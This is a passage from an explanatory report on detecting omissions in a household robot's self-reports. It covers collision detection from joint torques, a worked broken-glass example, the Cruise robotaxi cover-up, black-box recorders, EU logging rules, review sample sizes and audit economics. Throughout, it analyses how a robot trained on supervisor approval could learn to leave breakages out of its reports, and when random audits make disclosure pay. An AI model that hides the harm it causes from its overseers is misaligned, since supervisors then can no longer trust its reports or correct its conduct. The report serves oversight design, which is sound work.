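| Gemini 3.1 Pro, comparing neighbouring frames | 71% | 29% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, scoring a sequence of frames | 42% | 7% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4, scoring a sequence of frames | 59% | 14% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, scoring a sequence of frames | 54% | 16% | 82% |

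Every model recognised gains more often than losses. The general-purpose models missed between 71% and 93% of losses. When they scored a sequence and reported a loss, they were usually right, so a supervisor could take such an alarm seriously but could conclude very little from its absence. Some of the misses probably occurred because a model gave a moment the same score as the one before, which counts as neither a gain nor a loss.

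These losses included accidents that a supervisor would want to hear about. In a sample of 155 intervals with lost progress, 78% involved trouble handling an object, such as dropping it or failing to put it in the right place. In the rest, the robot did things in the wrong order or did something unrelated to the goal.

Some losses, such as when the robot takes a cup back out of the rack, are clear only from what it did earlier, and more context can help a model recognise them. RoboMeter, which processes many frames together, recognised 90% of these losses, while Robo-Dopamine, which compares two frames, recognised 41%. RoboMeter is also fast enough to run on all the video, since it processed about 2.1 hours of it in 46 seconds on one graphics processor.

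The newest general models may be considerably better at this. Zhao and Yang gave the models no log and asked for one verdict on each whole segment. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 89% of the segments with lost progress, GPT-6.1 Sol 85% and Qwen3.7 Flash 78%. Zhao and Yang warn against comparing these figures with the second-by-second ones, and a model could get some answers right from the segments' timing. When the models also had to give the opposite verdict on the reversed video, the shares fell to 79%, 76% and 62%. Each model therefore still missed at least one loss in five on this stricter test, even though someone had already cut out the segments.

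All these scores measure progress towards the robot's goal. Breaking a glass on the counter doesn't set back clearing the table, so even a perfect progress judge's score could stay the same when the glass falls.

### The omission check

An omission check doesn't depend on the goal. Software scans the entire record for physical events that might matter, and someone then asks which sentence of the report covers each of them. Four kinds of event are fairly easy to define:

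- *Contacts*, when something pushes against the arm.
- *Drops*, when the gripper suddenly holds less weight, or an object leaves it in mid-movement.
- *Loud sounds*, which software can pick out by volume and then label, as REFLECT does.
- *Unplanned stops*, when the joints stop following their commands.

Some controllers already record movements that the robot couldn't complete. On the real arm that Bai and colleagues used, a movement ends early if the arm strays too far from its commanded path, and the software returns "blocked" if the arm can't complete a movement. An omission check only needs to save these messages and look for them in the robot's report.

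Many of the events will be a normal part of the job, such as the contact and noise when a robot loads a dishwasher. The check therefore sets aside events that the plan explains, such as contact at the gripper during a planned grasp, and groups the remaining ones that occur together. It then looks for a sentence about each group in the robot's report. The sentence has to be specific enough for a reader to find the event, because "There were some minor issues" could describe almost anything.

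The software should list the events before anyone consults the robot's report, for the same reason that the judge in a claim check shouldn't see the report. A language model could then compare the list with the report, since both are short texts. Detecting the events is the difficult part. There seems to be no published trial of a complete omission check on a robot's report, but engineers have worked on parts of such a check for years, especially collision detection.

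### How joint torques reveal a collision

A robot arm can register a collision without touch sensors on its surface. The motors have to produce a certain torque at every joint to move the arm's own weight. If something pushes on the arm, the measured torque no longer matches. *Multi-layered Safety of Redundant Robot Manipulators via Task-oriented Planning and Control* (2024) uses the standard equation, given here with slightly simpler symbols:

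*Mq̈* + *Cq̇* + *g* = *τ* + *c*

Here *q* stands for the joint angles, *q̇* for their speeds and *q̈* for their accelerations. *M* describes how the arm's mass resists acceleration, *C* covers forces that arise from the motion itself, and *g* is the torque needed to hold the arm up against gravity. The left side is therefore the torque that the observed movement requires. On the right, *τ* is the torque from the motors and *c* is the torque from contact with something else. Rearranging gives

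*c* = (*Mq̈* + *Cq̇* + *g*) − *τ*

or predicted torque minus measured torque. In free movement the gap should be zero. In practice it never quite is, because the model of the arm is imperfect and the sensors are noisy. The software therefore reports a collision only when the gap exceeds a threshold. In *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression* (2019), the threshold comes from tests on recorded data and aims to limit both false alarms and missed collisions.

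Accelerations are hard to measure cleanly, so many systems compare momentum instead. The arm's momentum is *p* = *Mq̇*, which needs only positions and speeds. Software calculates what the momentum would be without any contact, subtracts that from the actual momentum, and multiplies the difference by a number *K* to obtain a *residual*, *r*. The residual follows the contact torque with a short delay:

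rate of change of *r* = *K*(*c* − *r*)

If a steady contact torque *c* begins at time zero, then after *t* seconds the residual is *c*(1 − e^(−*Kt*)).

As an invented example, suppose the kitchen robot's elbow knocks the glass hard enough to add 3 newton metres at the shoulder for 20 milliseconds, and the software reports a collision when the residual exceeds 2 newton metres. With *K* = 20 per second, the residual reaches only about 1.0 before the contact ends, so the software misses the knock. With *K* = 100, it reaches about 2.6, and the software reports a collision. But a high *K* also amplifies noise. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) explains that high values can produce false alarms, while low values cause delays and missed contacts.

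The pattern of residuals across the joints shows roughly where the contact was. According to *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018), the residual becomes non-zero at the joints between the robot's base and the point of contact. The software can therefore find the affected part of the arm by looking for the last joint, counting from the base, with a residual above the threshold. If the residuals are above the threshold at the shoulder but not at the wrist, the robot has hit something with the middle of its arm.

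A force sensor near the gripper helps to separate accidental contact from contact that is part of the task. *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (2022) points out that the robot's estimated torque mixes unexpected contact along the arm with expected contact at the gripper. The sensor can usually measure the expected part, which the software then subtracts. Without that step, lifting a plate would look like a small collision.

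Joint torques alone don't always describe a contact fully. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) gives the example of a two-joint limb that moves in a plane. The limb provides only two torque readings, but a push on it has three unknowns: two components of force and the position of the contact. An omission check doesn't need all three, because it mainly has to establish that a contact happened and roughly where. How well the check works depends more on how many light knocks the software misses.

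Light knocks are harder to detect on cheap arms. Many have no force sensors, so the software has to rely on joint readings and motor signals. *CoPRE* (2026) defines a weak contact as one that changes the torque little compared with its normal variation in free movement. It warns that when a system learns to predict torque from data, using readings that the contact has already affected can shift the prediction along with the measurement and shrink the gap between them. CoPRE avoids this by predicting from earlier readings and the commanded movement, and it gives less weight to joints with noisy readings.

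Contact with a glass may well be weak. Pushing a 300-gram glass slowly across a counter takes about 1 newton. Half a metre from the shoulder, that force adds about 0.5 newton metres of torque, far below the threshold in the example at any value of *K*. The glass breaks just as thoroughly if the elbow nudges it over the edge as if the elbow strikes it, so the size of a torque gap is a poor guide to the amount of damage.

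An omission check has some advantages over the software that stops a robot during a collision. That software has to react within milliseconds, and each false alarm interrupts the work. An omission check runs afterwards, so it can use a lower threshold and take later data into account. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* makes a similar point about progress judges, which can give more stable verdicts after an episode because they have both earlier and later images.

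It can also combine sensors. Suppose that, with low thresholds, the torque data and the microphone each produce 60 false alarms an hour at random times. About 3% of the torque alarms would have a sound alarm within one second before or after them. Keeping only these pairs would reduce 120 false alarms an hour to about two. The reduction would be smaller in practice because some harmless events, such as a plate touching the rack, set off both sensors. The rule would also discard anything that only one sensor picked up, including a glass that landed on a rug.

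### The broken glass, event by event

An omission check on the kitchen robot's original report, "The table is cleared and the dishes are in the dishwasher," might produce the following list. The times and the extra events are invented.

| Time | Event in the sensor record | Sensor | Sentence that reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:15–04:30 | Plates and cups move from the table to the rack | Cameras, gripper | "The table is cleared and the dishes are in the dishwasher." |
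| 01:20 | Clatter as a plate touches the rack | Microphone | The same sentence, since the noise is part of loading |
| 02:10.0 | Torque gap at the shoulder, none at the wrist | Joint torque sensors | None |
| 02:10.4 | Loud crash | Microphone | None |
| 03:40 | Arm stands still for six seconds | Joint positions and commands | None |
| Start and end | Glass on the counter in the first image, gone in the last | Camera | None |

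Both halves of the sentence pass the claim check. The omission check finds four events that no sentence describes, and three of them are consistent with an object falling off the counter. Something touched the middle of the arm at 02:10. The crash came about 0.4 seconds later, which is how long an object takes to fall from a 90 cm counter to the floor. A glass is also missing, which suggests that it was the object that fell.

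If the robot was carrying a plate at the time and the load on the gripper stayed the same, it didn't drop the plate, which rules out the most innocent explanation. The record still doesn't prove that the glass broke, because no camera covers the floor behind the counter. But a message such as "Possible collision and falling object near the counter, 02:10, not mentioned in the report" would give the supervisor a good reason to look.

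The pause at 03:40 is harmless because the robot was waiting while someone reached past it to open the fridge. A reviewer can see that in a few seconds of video, but the software can't easily tell this pause from one in which the arm was stuck against a cupboard door.

The result depends on which sensors were working. Without the microphone, the only evidence would be a brief torque gap and the glass's absence from the last image. If the elbow had nudged the glass gently, the torque gap might have been indistinguishable from noise. The software would then have to rely on comparing the first and last images. This works only if the camera happened to face the counter twice and the software compared areas the task didn't involve. Bai and colleagues' object detector found 93% of the objects in 100 test images. At that rate, software that compared two images of a busy counter would regularly report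 missing objects that were still there.

The check also assumes that the record is complete and that nobody has altered it.

### Harm that both checks miss

Some harm leaves no trace that the robot's sensors can pick up. A robot without a gas sensor could knock a stove knob and leave the gas on, and its cameras, microphone and joint readings might all look normal. Its sensors would also miss a scratch on the underside of a table or water that seeps under the floor. Adding sensors helps with harms a developer has thought of.

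Other harm comes after the recording stops. A fridge door that the robot left slightly open spoils the food overnight. A plate with a hairline crack breaks in someone's hands a week later. The knife that DeChant and colleagues' simulated robot left in the fridge could cut someone the next day. The robot's action with the knife was in the record, so a careful reviewer might have recognised the danger, but the crack may not have been visible to anyone. Someone who signs off either episode the same day would find no injury to connect with it.

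Sensors can also record a harmful action that looks like ordinary work. A robot that puts a wooden heirloom bowl in the dishwasher moves smoothly, touches nothing unexpectedly and makes no unusual noise. The same is true of a robot that throws out a bag of pills, or puts a cup on a shelf that its owner can't reach from a wheelchair. The detectors in the omission check would flag none of these actions, because nothing went wrong physically. The claim check might count the bowl as a correctly loaded dish.

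Navasardyan and colleagues had the impression that models were fairly good at recognising when a robot had handled the wrong object, but in those cases the instruction named the right one. An instruction to clear a table doesn't list everything that mustn't go in the dishwasher. A judge that knew the household could catch more of the resulting mistakes, provided that someone had told it which items to keep out.

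False alarms can make an omission check less useful, even for harm that the sensors record. Suppose a robot breaks something in one episode out of 200, and the check catches every breakage but also raises a false alarm in 4.6% of harmless episodes, the rate at which RUIBench's judge rejected Claude Code's true completions. Over 1,000 episodes, the supervisor would receive 5 real alarms and about 46 false ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. Lowering the threshold to catch gentle nudges would add more false alarms. After watching dozens of clips of harmless events, such as plates clattering, a reviewer may well stop opening them.

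## Who should keep the sensor record, and how much of it must be reviewed?

Checking a report for omissions requires a complete record and someone to review it. If the company that runs a robot holds the record and also writes the account of what happened, it largely controls what everyone else finds out. Investigators have documented one such case in detail, the crash of a driverless taxi in San Francisco in October 2023. People, not a language model, wrote the misleading account, but a robot's self-report could contain similar omissions.

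### What the taxi's software concluded

On the evening of 2 October, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against a red signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned. The taxi ran over her, stopped, then moved forward and dragged her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what the company told officials, and the engineering firm Exponent investigated the vehicle. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of the engineering report blacked out.

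Exponent concluded that probably neither the taxi nor a reasonable human driver would have avoided hitting the woman. The taxi then dragged her because its software had the wrong position for her and classified the collision as a side impact, although she was in front of the car. The software made this error because, just before the impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg.

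The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it was set to pull over in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong. The taxi stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again and reached 7.7 mph.

The vehicle's other data contradicted the software's conclusion. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the taxi's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never identified them as part of a person. About 3.8 seconds after the impact, the traction control reacted because her body resisted the car's movement. Two seconds later, a mismatch between the wheel speeds put the car into a fault state, which made it stop, apparently without having detected anyone underneath.

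A language model given only the software's conclusions might have reported "Side collision, pulled over." That would have been an honest mistake, and the same car's camera images and wheel data would have revealed it.

### What the company told officials

Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video that ended before the taxi moved again. The police let the company take the car instead of impounding it, in return for a copy of that video. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but employees were not notified until 6:28. Meanwhile, an engineer had worked out from other data that the car had probably moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had this information by the time the company met regulators later that morning.

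The company's main contacts were the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety across the United States, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had licensed the taxis.

| Who received the account | What Cruise provided | How it treated the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, morning meeting | A spoken summary and a video that failed before the second movement | Not mentioned |
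| NHTSA, that afternoon | A copy of the full video | Visible, but not pointed out |
| NHTSA, first two written reports | A description of the crash | Left out |
| DMV, meeting | A spoken summary and a video, though the two sides disagree about which one | Not mentioned |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, played several times | Not raised by Cruise, but officials noticed it and asked |
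| Journalists | A video that ended around the moment of impact | Left out |

The company also told journalists that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian." The car did stop, but only for an instant. Cruise kept giving out this statement through the afternoon of 3 October, hours after senior staff had learned about the dragging.

Cruise employees planned to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer questions. This left the officials to check for omissions, and they had to find the car's second movement without knowing it had happened. Only one of the nine camera views shows the dragging. A Cruise executive who presented the video to the mayor's office said she hadn't noticed the dragging. She said the mayor's adviser noticed that the car moved again but didn't ask about the woman. So even someone with the full record can miss the most important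 event in it.

The DMV believes it was shown a video that ended at the first stop. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played or tried to play the full video, but a search of the presenter's computer didn't settle the question. The DMV learned about the second movement from another agency and suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. A supervisor could avoid this kind of dispute by insisting on a copy of the file, as NHTSA did, instead of watching it on someone else's screen.

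### An omission with more than one cause

NHTSA's form required a description of events before, during and after the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024) records that the agency already had the full video when Cruise filed its first written report, but neither that report nor the next described the dragging. Cruise first described it in a written report to NHTSA on 3 November, a month after the crash, and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A separate NHTSA document records that Cruise recalled the collision software on 7 November because it could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still.

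An omission like this can come from ignorance in one person and from a choice, or at least poor judgement, in another. The paralegal who drafted the first report told investigators that he didn't know about the dragging. Before filing the second, he asked colleagues for updates and checked an internal database, but he found nothing new and repeated the same description. However, at least one of the lawyers who received his first draft for approval had discussed the car's second movement that morning, and it appears in the notes from that discussion as the "biggest issue".

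Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead regulators. It argued that a company trying to hide the dragging from one agency would be unlikely to send the full video to another. That is a reasonable argument about the meetings, but it doesn't explain why the written reports left out the dragging. The law firm also had a conflict of interest, since its clients included both Cruise and GM, and its report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions (Smith, 2024).

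*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2024) reports that Cruise later accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The company agreed to pay $500,000 in return for a deferred prosecution. Although the admission came from a settlement rather than a trial, it is hard to reconcile with a simple failure of communication.

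The investigation also shows why data can be better evidence than witnesses. Koopman (2024), in a safety analysis of the crash, notes that Cruise dismissed many of its leaders and then cut its workforce by 24%. After losing their jobs, some contractors who had been at the scene declined interviews or didn't respond, as did two remote operators who, according to earlier interview notes, had noticed the car moving after the impact. The camera images and wheel data were still available.

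No published investigation seems to describe a comparable case in which a language-model robot caused an injury or breakage and then left it out of its own report. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few of these robots work without someone nearby, and nobody has a reason to investigate an incident if the robot successfully leaves it out.

### The ethical black box

Aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators don't have to rely on the airline's account of a crash. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed the same for robots. Their recorder would continuously store timestamped records of what the robot senses, the commands it sends its motors, and relevant internal state, such as its decisions. After an accident, investigators could use these records to work out what happened and why.

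For the kitchen robot, such a recorder would hold the crash and the jolt in the arm, whether or not the language model had received them. It should store the sensor signals before other software interprets them. In the case of Cruise's taxi, a recorder that stored only the software's conclusions would have kept "side impact" and lost the camera images that contradicted it.

IEEE 7001, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, from 0 for none up to 5. It sets out separate levels for several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For investigators, the levels depend largely on what the system records and how easily someone can make sense of it. The standard doesn't prescribe a level for any particular robot, so a manufacturer can choose a low one unless someone, such as a buyer, asks for a higher one.

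### What EU law requires

Two European laws make some recording compulsory, though neither requires an ethical black box.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. The logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor the system after its sale. The provider and any business that uses the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. A private person who uses a robot at home has no such duty, so the provider would normally be responsible for a household robot's logs.

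These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments this July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Whether the logging duty applies to a particular robot depends on the role AI plays in its safety and on how the amended Act divides requirements between itself and machinery law.

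That second law, the EU Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Certain machines that operate with some autonomy and change their own behaviour must be able to record data about their safety software's decisions, and the data must be kept for one year. Its only purpose is to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements. The rule does not give supervisors a right to the data when they want to check what a robot did.

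Neither law covers the whole sensor record. The AI Act requires a log of events, so software must recognise an event before it can log it. REFLECT's list of object states for the real kitchen had no entry for "broken", and a legally adequate log could have the same gap. The Machinery Regulation covers the decisions of safety software, but a robot's elbow may brush a glass without triggering such a decision.

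### Who should hold the record?

Neither law gives the record to an independent keeper. The manufacturer usually has it, which makes sense for repairs and improvements because its engineers are best able to read the data. But the manufacturer also has an interest in approval, as Cruise did when it held the only complete record of the crash and chose which excerpts everyone else saw.

For a household, the robot's owner is an obvious alternative, since the recordings are of the owner's home. But the owner may prefer that nobody examines the record, for example if a visitor cuts a hand on the broken glass. An insurer or a specialist company could hold a copy instead, though few people would want a stranger to have months of video and sound from their kitchen.

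A sensible compromise would be to give a copy of the record to each of two parties with different interests, and to encrypt the copy kept outside the home so that its keeper can open it only for an audit or after an accident. Joint and torque data take up little space and reveal less about a family than video does, so the keeper could store them longer. The model that writes the report should have no control over either copy. None of the published robot studies tests this arrangement, and its cost could be a serious obstacle for a cheap household robot.

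An independently stored record helps uncover problems only if someone reviews it. Cruise's full video existed for more than four hours before the company told its employees about it, and in a household, the recording of the crash behind the counter might stay in storage, unreviewed, until the law allows its deletion.

### How many episodes does a supervisor have to review?

Suppose that a robot causes some kind of harm in a share *p* of its episodes. A reviewer picks episodes at random and always recognises the harm when it is there. The chance that one review finds nothing is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* reviews all find nothing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, the reviewer needs

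(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For harm in 1% of episodes, this gives 298.1, so the reviewer has to examine 299 episodes. The number is approximately 3 divided by *p*. The last column below is based on five minutes per review.

| Share of episodes with harm | Reviews for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
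| 1 in 200 | 598 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

The number of reviews needed hardly depends on how many episodes have been run, unless that number is small. Reviewing 299 episodes gives the same assurance for a fleet that has run a million as for one that has run a hundred thousand. For a robot that has run only 1,000 episodes, ten of them with harm, about 260 reviews would be enough.

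If all 299 reviews find nothing, the supervisor can be fairly confident that the harm occurs in less than 1% of episodes, but a fleet that runs 10,000 episodes a week could still be breaking close to 100 glasses a week. The result also applies only to the software the robots were running in the reviewed episodes, so the reviews have to be repeated after a major update.

Reviewers also miss some breakages. If they recognise only half of them, they will find harm in 0.5% of episodes when the true rate is 1%, and they will need 598 reviews.

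The sample must be random. If the supervisor reviews only the episodes in which the robot reports a problem, they will miss the breakages it doesn't report. Reviewing only the episodes that an automatic omission check flags is better, but it can't show how many breakages the check misses. A supervisor with limited time could review the flagged episodes first and add a random sample of the others.

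Random review works well for frequent, moderate harm such as broken glasses. It is impractical for an injury that happens once in 10,000 episodes, because finding one case would take about 2,500 hours of review, more than a year of full-time work. Supervisors would have to learn about such injuries from alarms, complaints and deliberate tests.

### When does an audit make care pay?

Reviews measure how often harm occurs, and they can also change what the robot learns if the developer uses the results in training. In the earlier example, training on approval favoured a robot that cleared the table fast and didn't report what it broke, because careful clearing was worth 7, while a fast run with unreported breakages looked worth 9 to the supervisor.

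Now suppose the supervisor audits a randomly chosen share *a* of episodes against the sensor record. An audit always reveals whether something broke. If an audit shows that the robot broke a glass and didn't report it, the supervisor subtracts an extra penalty *F* from the episode's true value of −10.

Without an audit, a silent fast run still earns 9. With one, it earns 10 in the 80% of cases in which nothing broke, and −10 − *F* in the other 20%. The average for an audited run is

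0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10 − *F*) = 6 − 0.2*F*

Combining audited and unaudited runs gives

average reward for silent fast clearing = (1 − *a*) × 9 + *a* × (6 − 0.2*F*) = 9 − *a*(3 + 0.2*F*)

Careful clearing earns 7 whether or not anyone audits it. It therefore wins if 9 − *a*(3 + 0.2*F*) is less than 7, which means

*a* > 2 / (3 + 0.2*F*)

The supervisor has to audit just over 15% of episodes when the extra penalty *F* is 50, and 67% when there is no extra penalty. The share is higher without the penalty because the audit then only replaces a flattering estimate with the true value.

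A robot could also clear fast and report its breakages. Its average reward would be 5.2 without audits and at most 6 with them, because an audit raises the reward for a run without a breakage from 9 to 10. Careful clearing earns a higher average reward at every audit rate.

### When does an audit make disclosure pay?

A separate calculation applies once a glass is already on the floor. An honest report earns −10. A silent one earns 9 if nobody audits the episode and −10 − *F* if somebody does:

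average reward for silence after a breakage = (1 − *a*) × 9 + *a* × (−10 − *F*) = 9 − *a*(19 + *F*)

Honesty wins if this is less than −10, so

*a* > 19 / (19 + *F*)

| Extra penalty *F* | Audit rate above which careful clearing wins | Audit rate above which disclosure wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | None |
| 10 | 40% | 66% |
| 50 | 15% | 28% |
| 200 | 5% | 9% |

With no penalty for concealment (*F* = 0), no audit rate makes disclosure the better choice for the robot. Even if the supervisor audited every episode, reporting honestly and staying silent would both earn −10.

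Between the two thresholds, training produces a careful robot that still has a reason to hide its accidents. At *F* = 50 and an audit rate of 20%, silent fast clearing earns 6.4 on average, so careful clearing earns more. But a robot that has just broken a glass on a fast run can expect −4.8 if it stays silent and −10 if it reports the breakage. Careful clearing never breaks anything in this example, but real robots will have accidents however carefully they move. If auditing 20% of episodes reduces breakages, that doesn't show that the reports have become complete.

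### What the thresholds assume

The figures depend on four assumptions besides the invented payoffs. The robot cannot predict which episodes the supervisor will audit. After an unaudited silent run, the supervisor stays 95% sure that nothing broke. Training finds the behaviour with the highest average reward. The model that writes the report has information about the breakage, because otherwise the penalty would punish an honest misjudgement.

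Audits can also miss breakages. Suppose an audit finds a breakage with probability *d* and otherwise leaves the supervisor's judgement at 9. The audit rate needed for disclosure then becomes 19 / [*d*(19 + *F*)]. With *F* = 50, it rises from 28% to 34% if audits find 80% of breakages, and to 55% if they find half. If they find fewer than about 28%, disclosure isn't worthwhile even when the supervisor audits everything.

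A larger penalty could make up for this, since, judging by the table, *F* = 200 needs only a third as many audits as *F* = 50. But a larger penalty also makes false accusations more harmful. If audits raised false alarms as often as RUIBench's judge does, robots that had broken nothing would regularly lose 200 points. A person should therefore confirm any finding of concealment before the penalty applies.

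Large, rare penalties are also hard to learn from. If a robot breaks something in one episode out of 200 and the supervisor audits 28% of episodes, 1,000 training episodes will include only one or two audited breakages on average. The robot may never encounter the penalty meant to change its behaviour. Developers could partly solve this by training in simulation, where auditing every episode takes almost no effort. They would still need to test whether honesty learned in a simulated kitchen carries over to a real one.

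### Costly verification

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) treats the deterrent effect of a punishment as a combination of its size and the chance of getting caught. Catching people costs more than raising a fine, so an authority can save money by inspecting less and fining more. In the table, likewise, a larger *F* makes up for a smaller *a*. The penalty in a robot's training reward isn't limited by ability to pay, as a fine is, but the false accusations and rare examples just described limit it in practice.

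Robert Townsend introduced the idea of *costly state verification* in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). A borrower knows how well a business did, but a lender can find out only by paying for an inspection. In the simplest version, the best contract resembles ordinary debt, and the lender inspects only when the borrower claims to be unable to repay in full.

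The lender checks bad reports because the borrower gains by reporting bad results. The kitchen robot gains by reporting good results, so the audits in the example should fall on reports without a breakage. A supervisor who copied the lender's rule literally would investigate every robot that admitted a breakage and approve every robot that didn't, which would make honesty even less attractive. When a robot admits a breakage, the supervisor needs to check only enough to find the glass and sweep it up.

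The lender always inspects after some reports and never after others. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png, in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989), found that random audits do better in a model of this kind. Random audits are also the practical choice for robots, because a supervisor who had to inspect every report that mentions no breakage would again be watching nearly everything.

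Another way to reduce the number of audits is to go easier on those who come forward. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed this for law enforcement in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In the kitchen, suppose that a robot that reports a breakage gets *H* points back. Honesty then beats silence when

*a* > (19 − *H*) / (19 + *F*)

With *F* = 50 and *H* = 5, the required audit rate falls from 28% to about 20%, and careful clearing still earns the most. With *H* = 10, the rate falls to 13%, but the discount is too large. A robot that clears fast and reports every breakage earns more than 7.2 on average, compared with 7 for careful clearing. Training would then produce a robot that clears fast and honestly reports every glass it breaks.

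All these schemes rely on the supervisor continuing to audit. If the audits work, reviewers will spend weeks looking at episodes in which the robot broke nothing or reported what it broke, and a manager may well decide to cut the audits. At *F* = 50 and five minutes per audit, a fleet with 1,000 episodes a day needs about 23 hours of review every day to keep disclosure worthwhile. A developer can fix the audit rate in software during training, but once the robots are on sale, someone has to keep paying for the reviews.
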